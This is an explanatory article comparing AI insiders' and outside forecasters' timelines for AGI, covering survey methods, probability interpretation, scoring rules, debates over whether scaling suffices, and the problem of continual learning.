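# How AI researchers' timeline probabilities compare with outside forecasts

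## Who makes these forecasts and what their probabilities mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a system that can do the whole range of mental work that humans do, although nearly every forecaster defines it differently. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about timelines since at least 2009, and forecasting tournaments, betting sites and small research groups now produce their own.

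Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary a lot depending on who makes them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that leaders of the companies building the most capable ("frontier") models say AGI is two to five years away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from April and May 2026, gives a median forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, from a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Part of this gap is disagreement about the technology, and part probably comes from comparing numbers that mean different things.

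An insider, in what follows, is a person who works, or recently worked, at a company that trains frontier models. An outside forecast is one made by people who do not. (Writers on forecasting also use "outside view" for reasoning from base rates, meaning how often similar things happened before. That is a separate idea, and plenty of outside forecasters don't reason that way.)

### The groups, from the companies outward

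Leaders and staff at AI companies volunteer predicted dates in essays, interviews and policy submissions, and usually nobody scores those dates or pays for their accuracy. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It also notes that people who run AI companies were always going to be bullish on AI, need to raise money, and have been too optimistic in the past.

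Specialist forecasters work on AI timelines full time or close to it, and they are mostly self-selected. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. METR is a research nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on current events and, as 80,000 Hours points out, an unusual interest in AI.

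These groups' forecasts combine model output with judgment. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has huge weaknesses, including that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend until it reaches the level they think full automation requires. Regular, dated updates at least let other people check the forecasters' track record.

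The distinction between specialists and insiders is unclear. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before METR reported in November 2026 on the company's pace of development, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. The article also quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Such people may have seen things that other outsiders haven't, though the companies don't pay them as researchers.

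Published researchers, meaning authors at the main machine-learning venues, are a much larger group, and most do not work at frontier companies. The best-known surveys of them come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six venues, up from two in 2022. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' pay did not depend on how accurate their forecasts were. Grace and colleagues caution that respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill.

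The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated papers, economists who study technology, people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and staff of policy institutes. Invitees could also recommend others. The first three surveys drew 339 experts. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 for a full year and, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, awards prizes for accuracy.

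Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 18% of the people in the institute's original target group worked at a top AI lab, compared with 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the lab employees who did respond, and report that their main results barely changed. This suggests that the shortage of lab staff had little effect on the results, but it can't show whether the lab staff who declined think like those who accepted. According to the paper's appendix, several panelists also skip questions on which they hold inside information, so LEAP loses the forecasts of the people whose knowledge would be most useful on those questions.

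Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The 60 on LEAP either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or earned the label later through the public site Good Judgment Open. They earn half the experts' fee and spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts. Their skill is well documented for questions that resolve within months, but it is unclear whether it carries over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

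Finally, some forecasts come from open platforms that anyone can join. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast and scores users when a question resolves. Its main AGI question has nearly 2,000 forecasts. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus users, too, are unusually keen on AI. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly play money and the price serves as the probability. Traders can profit before a question resolves by guessing which way other traders will move the price, so the price on a distant event partly reflects what traders think others believe.

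### What a probability and a date mean

A 30% chance of AGI by 2030 is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes AGI will arrive by then. It can't be a frequency, because AGI will arrive once or never. One way to define strength of belief is through bets. Somebody who honestly gives 30% should be indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030 and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 30 red and 70 white balls is red. Frequencies apply only across many forecasts, where about 30% of the events a good forecaster calls 30% likely should happen.

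A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates. F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by year t. F rises over time and may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. The median date is the year when F reaches 50%. Forecasts with the same median can differ in how steeply F climbs on either side of it.

The median year can also differ from the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 55% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her probabilities through 2029 add up to only 45%, so her median is 2030 or later. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had roughly this pattern. Many readers took the title as the date its authors expected, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were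 somewhat later.

LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Someone who holds both views gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050.

Group medians hide more than individual ones. Take an invented panel of five people:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2050 | Median date |
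| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 95% | 2029 |
| B | 40% | 80% | 2033 |
| C | 15% | 50% | 2050 |
| D | 4% | 30% | 2070 |
| E | 1% | 10% | 2110 |

The group's median date is 2050, but only one of the five panelists, C, gave that date. A and B expect AGI within about a decade, and E doubts that any of the five will live to see it. A headline saying that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would therefore be misleading.

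The group median can also stay the same when someone's forecast changes. If B shifts from 2033 to 2028, the median remains 2050, but if C alone moves to 2040, the median drops ten years. Recruitment can have a larger effect than either change. If two company employees who each say 2028 join the original five, the median falls seventeen years, to 2033, without anybody changing their mind.

There is also more than one way to combine forecasts from different people. The median panelist above gives 15% to AGI by 2030, but the average of the five probabilities is 26% because A's is so high. LEAP mostly reports medians of individual answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. Their date of 2047 for HLMI is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which isn't quite the median researcher's date, though people often describe it that way.

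Real panels are about as divided as the invented one. On LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

The stated probabilities are less firm than they look, because they depend partly on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by given years, and others for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. Most respondents presumably didn't have a worked-out distribution in mind and built one on the spot from what the question supplied.

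Some figures reported as probabilities are estimates of something else. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had actually estimated the percentage of LEAP members who would pick "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. These are different quantities, since a person could be certain both that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and that most of the panel will pick something slower. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

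### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Two scores are standard for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, x, or (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

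Suppose an insider gives 90% to some AI milestone falling within the year and an outside forecaster gives 30%. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The two rules treat near-certain forecasts very differently when they are wrong. If the insider had said 99% and been wrong, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score would have doubled to 4.61. A wrong forecast of 100% scores 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the log rule.

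Both scores are "proper", which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is b and reports p, her expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). She controls only the first term, which is zero when p = b.

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantiles with a related rule. A quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose the rule were applied to dates, and a forecaster gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035. She would lose 0.75 × 4 = 3 points if it arrived four years earlier, in 2031, but only 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if it arrived four years later, in 2039. This uneven penalty makes her honest 25% date the best one to report. However, Murphy and colleagues mention that big prizes for the top few can tempt people into more extreme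 forecasts than they believe, since a cautious forecast rarely wins a contest.

One resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. The outside forecaster in the example gave the milestone a 30% chance, so its arrival should surprise her only mildly. Questions about AGI itself haven't resolved, so payments for accuracy can't yet have directly shaped the 2050 figure. LEAP partly addresses this by including questions that resolve sooner, some as early as the end of 2025, and looking for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

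### Three kinds of insider statement

Outside forecasts are usually numerical because forecasters enter them in forms with fields for numbers, whereas insiders' statements usually are not. It matters a lot which of the following kinds of insider statement one is reading.

- An explicit probability gives an event, a deadline and a number. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that the probability of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 was about 100%. The event is vague, but the number could in principle go straight into a scoring rule (where, under the log score, it would be a reckless thing to have said).
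- A date without a probability gives only an event and a time. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027. He may have meant a median, a most likely year, or something he was 90% sure of.
- A company target states what a firm is trying to do. *AI 2027* cites Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI was setting its sights on superintelligence. A firm can sensibly aim at a goal that its own staff think it will probably miss, so a target puts no particular number on success.

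Only forecasts given as explicit probabilities can be compared directly with survey results, but people convert other forecasts into probabilities anyway. For example, 80,000 Hours has a table of the year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and it lists 2026 for company leaders. In the text, 80,000 Hours reports only that those leaders expect AGI in two to five years, so the 25% seems to be the reviewer's interpretation. That interpretation may be fair, but much of the measured gap between insiders and outsiders can depend on such a conversion.

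Words such as "likely" express a probability without giving a number. In November 2026, Christiano spoke of a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months, which one listener could take to mean 5% and another 40%.

Even explicit probabilities can be compared only if they concern the same milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" at mid-2028, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August he gave a 50% chance before 2029 to a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a stronger system that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the project's forecasters all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming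 no substantial deliberate slowdown. None of these forecasts is for AGI as LEAP defines it, which requires beating strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at limited cost. Reviewing the same round of updates in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that different people are talking about different things and that only the careful ones say which.

### Continual learning and scaling

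Insiders and outsiders also disagree about what would have to happen before AGI, and most of that disagreement involves two terms. Continual learning means learning efficiently and lastingly from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills, as a new employee gets better at a job over months. It differs from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. LEAP's experts named weak continual learning among the main limitations of AI in 2025, though researchers dispute what would count as solving it.

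Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to known methods. People who say scaling will be enough mean that more of these inputs would lead to AGI without a fundamentally new idea. Companies also refine their methods while they scale, so two people can see the same progress and disagree about whether scaling produced it.

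## Researchers' estimates that scaling will be enough

People who say that "scaling will work" may mean any of three things:

- Measured trends will continue. Models keep getting better on tests at about the recent rate.
- Scaled current methods will reach AGI. Companies get there with methods they already have, using amounts of computing power, data and money that they can actually obtain.
- AGI needs no further conceptual advance. The ideas researchers already have are enough in principle, even if nobody can afford to scale them that far.

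Anyone who expects scaling current methods to produce AGI must also think that AGI needs no further conceptual advance. The reverse doesn't follow, since known ideas could be enough in principle but require more electricity than the world generates. Continuing trends wouldn't settle either question, because models could keep improving on tests while lacking some ability that no test covers, or keep improving only because researchers keep having new ideas.

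The trend may already have needed new ideas to continue. For years the biggest gains came from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, and each new model used far more computing power than the one before. In 2024 progress in chatbots seemed to slow. Then companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the relevant field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, while OpenAI's o1, which had the extra training, scored about 70% in late 2024. Whether scaling alone had begun to stall depends on whether reasoning training counts as a new idea or as a known technique applied at scale.

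"Current methods" also change through routine improvement. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of ten every two years. Together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly twelvefold a year, with nearly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, coming from better algorithms. Someone who takes "current methods" to mean only today's methods is therefore judging a much weaker programme than the one the companies are running.

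### What the surveys asked

Three surveys have asked researchers about versions of these claims. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* gives another figure from what looks like the same survey. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Romania's Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, as did France's Alliancy in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

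| Survey | Sample | Claim the question bears on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, May–June 2022 | 327 NLP authors | Scaled current methods are enough (for NLP problems, not AGI) | 17% agree |
| AAAI, March 2025 | Up to 475 | Scaled current methods will reach AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| Probably the same survey, from RTInsights | Up to 475 | AGI needs no further conceptual advance | 84% say neural networks alone are not enough |
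| Cybernews, October 2026, from Playtech | 103 | AGI needs no further conceptual advance | 52.4% say it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods suffice, 26.2% that they may |
| Cybernews, October 2026, from Alliancy | 103 | The same claim, but for superintelligence | 69.6% say it needs a breakthrough |

None of these results concerns whether measured trends will continue, which is the easiest of the claims to check.

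The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, because respondents were judging the "established existing techniques" of a time before ChatGPT. The statement they were given allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century, which made it easier to agree with. But it also required scaled-up techniques to be enough to practically solve any important real-world NLP problem, so a respondent who could think of one exception had reason to disagree. The 17% figure for agreement includes people who only weakly agreed and leaves out those who declined to take a side.

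Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what share of the field would agree that scaling will be enough. The average guess, 47%, was too high, and it was the largest error in the survey. Some of that could be noise, since people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle. But the same respondents guessed well below the actual figures for rival views: half said that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of expert-designed assumptions built into models. They consistently overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling. Anyone who infers researchers' views from conference talk or social media could easily make the same mistake today.

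In the same survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Since only 17% thought scaling would solve everything in NLP, roughly 40% or more of the sample saw significant steps toward AGI but didn't think scaling would be enough even for NLP.

The sample was 73% academic and 22% industrial. It included about 5% of eligible researchers, those who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The high share of academics could affect the results. When Michael and colleagues asked whether private firms have too much influence on the field, 82% of academics said yes, compared with 58% of people in industry.

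### The 76% figure

Critics of short timelines cite AAAI's survey more than any other. It accompanied the work of 24 experienced researchers, who wrote about 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, led the group. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

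The 76% probably comes from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, suggest that 160 people answered its questions. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI warns of this kind of self-selection in its own results.

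In the report, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. "Current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only those. The broader reading makes the result more striking, since respondents were also doubting reinforcement learning, image models and combinations of all these approaches.

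The 76% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that researchers give scaling a 24% chance. A respondent who thinks scaling has a 30% chance of producing AGI would tick "unlikely". Suppose the doubters gave it 20% on average and everyone else gave it 70%. The group's average probability would then be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 70%, or about 32%. Many investors and governments would consider a 32% chance of AGI from existing methods very important, and the survey is compatible with that figure, though also with a much lower one.

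AAAI's respondents seem to lean toward a different research tradition from the one behind frontier models. In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. This fits with the 84% who doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. Rossi says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks" and must truly understand before it can approach AGI. Researchers who have spent their careers on symbolic methods may see a real gap that others miss, but they are also the people most likely to expect AGI to need those methods.

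### The Cybernews survey

The October 2026 survey is the most recent, which matters a lot in this field, but its method is the weakest. Cybernews ran it online between 1 and 9 October. Respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and unreviewed preprints counted. Of the respondents, 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and only 21.4% in North America, where most of the frontier companies are. Playtech doesn't give a response rate or explain how Cybernews found the respondents, and it cautions that the results aren't a consensus of the scientific community. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52.4% figure would be about ten percentage points either way, so the survey can't establish that a majority of researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough.

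Some of the answers are inconsistent. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI in this sense already exists, which would mean that current methods were enough to build it. Yet only 20 said that current methods suffice, so at least three seem to believe that AGI exists and that current methods might not be enough to build it.

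In the survey, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66.0% thought that AGI either exists already or could arrive within five years. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18.4% must have said both, so they didn't see the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait.

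The drop from 76% in 2025 to 52.4% in 2026 doesn't show that researchers have become more confident in scaling, because the questions differed. The 2025 figure is the share who doubted that scaling current methods would reach AGI, while the 2026 figure is the share who thought AGI needs a breakthrough. The first share should be larger even if nobody has changed their mind, since it should include everyone who thinks a breakthrough is needed, plus people who doubt scaling for practical reasons such as cost. Cybernews also offered an intermediate answer, that current methods may suffice, which 26.2% chose.

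### What outside date forecasts imply about scaling

The AGI questions on Metaculus and LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, are about when AGI will arrive. They don't cover whether its builders will use language models or need a breakthrough first, so the forecasts don't give a probability for any of the three scaling claims.

LEAP's numbers put an upper limit on the probability that scaling current methods will produce AGI by 2050. A panelist who shares LEAP's median views on whether and when AGI will arrive gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Scaling is only one way that could happen, so the panelist can't consistently give AGI from scaling more than 40% by that date. The numbers don't set a lower limit, since the panelist could give scaling 35% and all other routes together 5%, or the opposite. The upper limit is still useful for comparison with company leaders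 who treat AGI from scaling within a few years as the default.

### People with frontier experience disagree

People who have led research at frontier companies disagree about whether scaling is enough, and those who predict similar dates often give different reasons. Coverage tends to present the debate as one between companies and academics. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), for example, reports that many researchers see the company leaders' claims as marketing spin.

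Dario Amodei's published case extrapolates from the rate of progress. In November 2024 he said that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing, it makes you think AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes this beside similar short remarks from other company leaders. Amodei was assuming that measured trends would continue and that they lead to AGI, and he gave no probability for either assumption. Sam Altman has made a stronger claim about the ideas needed for AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", which, if he meant it literally, implies that no further conceptual advance is needed.

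Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doubts that current ideas are enough to reach AGI. In January 2026, he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" first (Fortune, 2026). The gaps he listed were learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. He also sets an unusually high standard for AGI, which he says must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. Yet a year earlier he had said that AGI was probably three to five years away. He appears to expect the missing breakthroughs fairly soon, perhaps at his own company.

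Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, helped start the scaling era and now doubts how much more scaling can deliver. In November 2025 he questioned the belief that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed", and said he didn't think that was true. At fourfold growth a year, training runs get 100 times larger in a little over three years, so Sutskever was denying that about three years of growth in computing power would be transformative on its own. He didn't rule out further gains from scale.

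Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long been the best-known sceptic with frontier experience. Mint's *Future of AI* lists him with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among those who think AI still has a long way to go, and lists Amodei, Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman among those who think AGI is a couple of years away. This grouping is based on dates, where Hassabis would be nearer to Altman, but he would be nearer to LeCun on whether AGI needs new ideas. Both groups have commercial interests, since LeCun and Li also run AI companies.

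Both sides also cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use computing power eventually beat the alternatives by a large margin. People often quote the essay in favour of scaling language models, and Michael and colleagues treated their scaling statement as a strong version of its lesson. But Sutton was comparing general methods with methods that rely on knowledge built in by experts. The essay leaves open which general method will reach AGI, so someone could accept all of it and still think that the right method hasn't been invented yet.

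Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and leads its thinking on AGI, has shown the clearest change of view since September 2026. Inc. Russia reports that late in the year he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of scientific results produced with AI. Insiders rarely state an exact probability and then an exact revision. But his forecast is only about the date, and he may have become more confident because he expects scaling to be enough, because he expects the missing breakthroughs to come sooner, or both.

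### How far trends and benchmarks support scaling

For more than a decade, performance on many tests has risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training computing power. Researchers had published formal versions of this relationship, called scaling laws, by 2020, and people who followed that work weren't surprised by GPT-4. The main argument for scaling is that if inputs keep growing for several more years, performance will pass human level on one kind of task after another until few are left.

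Predictions that scaling couldn't do specific things have a poor record, which is a point in favour of scaling. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within a year, GPT-4 could answer a question about this example. The failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about claiming that scaling will never achieve something, though it doesn't refute LeCun's wider view of how machines need to learn about the physical world.

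A much harder test has since come from mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not officially recognised the proof.

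If the proof stands, it is very strong evidence that measured trends have continued into original research, but weaker evidence that AGI needs no conceptual advance. A language model worked with a mathematician and a formal proof checker, and the checker is the kind of symbolic tool that many AAAI respondents thought neural networks would need. Supporters of scaling can answer that attaching a proof checker to a model is ordinary engineering. The proof would also fall short of Hassabis's definition, which requires AI to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, a task he calls "much harder" than solving those people have already posed.

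The extrapolation also has a time limit, because funding, chips and research staff probably can't keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. If scaling current methods hasn't produced AGI by about then, further progress would have to be slower or come from better ideas. The next few years are therefore unusually informative about whether scaling is enough.

### Data inefficiency, cost and missing abilities

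*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, makes one of the more detailed cases against scaling being enough. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Legg's 65% is more than 650 times as high and has an earlier deadline. The two forecasts probably use different definitions of AGI, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

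The central argument is that AI learns slowly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated a large set of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The author generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, a total of 23 years, which would mean the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. The author concludes that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and that giving a slow learner more data adds many skills but not that ability.

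AlphaStar is a poor stand-in for a current language model, however. It was a specialist that had to learn one game almost from scratch. A language model goes through its inefficient training once, and that training then serves millions of users and the many new tasks the model can pick up by in-context learning. The AlphaStar comparison doesn't show whether in-context learning goes deep enough to replace continual learning, which is what matters for scaling.

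The resources needed are a more direct obstacle. The essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that companies would need a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year to scale up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as they already have. That means multiplying it by roughly another million, since the essay's author says that repeating the step would take a trillion data centres. If the calculation is right, companies can't repeat the recent gains from reasoning training just by spending more on the same procedure.

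Ord's figure assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it is now. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing power needed by a factor of ten every two years, twelve years of progress would be equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing power, without any extra electricity. Nobody knows whether reinforcement learning will improve at that rate. Because this reply relies on better methods, the need for computing power remains a serious problem for scaling current methods as they are, but it is a much smaller one for the view that AGI needs no fundamental breakthrough.

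The data for many skills also doesn't exist. According to the essay, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, mainly for privacy reasons, high-stakes negotiations happen in private, and models can't yet learn from video the way they learn from text. Reinforcement learning partly gets around the shortage, since a model can generate its own attempts at a maths problem and train on the correct ones. That works best where a computer can easily check the answer, whereas a therapist's success takes months to judge.

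Critics also doubt that models can generalise to situations unlike those in their training. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another forum post from November 2025, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. It also cites Sutskever's concern about reliability. The scaling essay made the stronger claim that language models had produced trillions of words but no known example of a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. A year later, the Riemann proof looks like a major counterexample. Models may still generalise poorly in fields that, unlike mathematics, have no proof checker to catch mistakes, but critics can no longer claim that models never get beyond their training data.

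According to The Decoder's summary, AAAI's panel named similar weaknesses in current designs: poor long-term planning, no continuous learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning and real-world interaction. The list overlaps considerably with the one Hassabis gave ten months later. His company builds frontier models and most of AAAI's respondents are academics, so insiders and outsiders can agree quite closely about what is missing even when they disagree about dates.

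The disagreement about dates may then reflect a disagreement about who will supply the missing ideas. If AI systems built with current methods can do AI research, they might find the breakthroughs themselves, and AGI could arrive quickly even though scaling alone wasn't enough. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said that AI can already accelerate its own development with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, rely on much the same possibility. The scaling essay rejects it because research changes constantly, and a system that can't adapt from a small amount of new data can't do the job. On that view, human researchers would have to solve continual learning before companies could automate AI research.

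## Estimates of when continual learning will be solved

People on both sides of the argument about scaling name continual learning among the things current AI lacks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave its absence as his main reason for expecting AI to transform office work later than many of his guests do. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his show, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. He thought that was impressive, but he couldn't give a model feedback that would make it any better the following week.

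### Why a deployed model stops learning

A model's weights set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are useful, and then the developer freezes them and releases the model. Corrections that users type after that don't change the weights. A chatbot may still seem to remember its user, because the company stores text about past chats in a separate database and feeds it back to the model.

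The obvious fix is to keep training after release, but new training damages old knowledge. A network spreads each skill over many weights, and the same weights serve many skills. Write θ for the weights and L_new(θ) for the model's error on the new material. An ordinary training step is

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

where ∇L_new(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. The model's error on older material appears nowhere in the formula. If a law firm trains a model on contracts for a month, the model's French can fall apart simply because nothing protects it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they described it in small networks as early as 1989. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news site, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so extra scale doesn't obviously cure it.

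One remedy is to add a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much earlier skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model forgets if λ is near zero and can't learn anything new if λ is very large. Another remedy, replay, mixes old training examples with new ones, which requires keeping the old data and processing it again. Human brains seem to ease the dilemma by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap between them, while the neocortex changes slowly.

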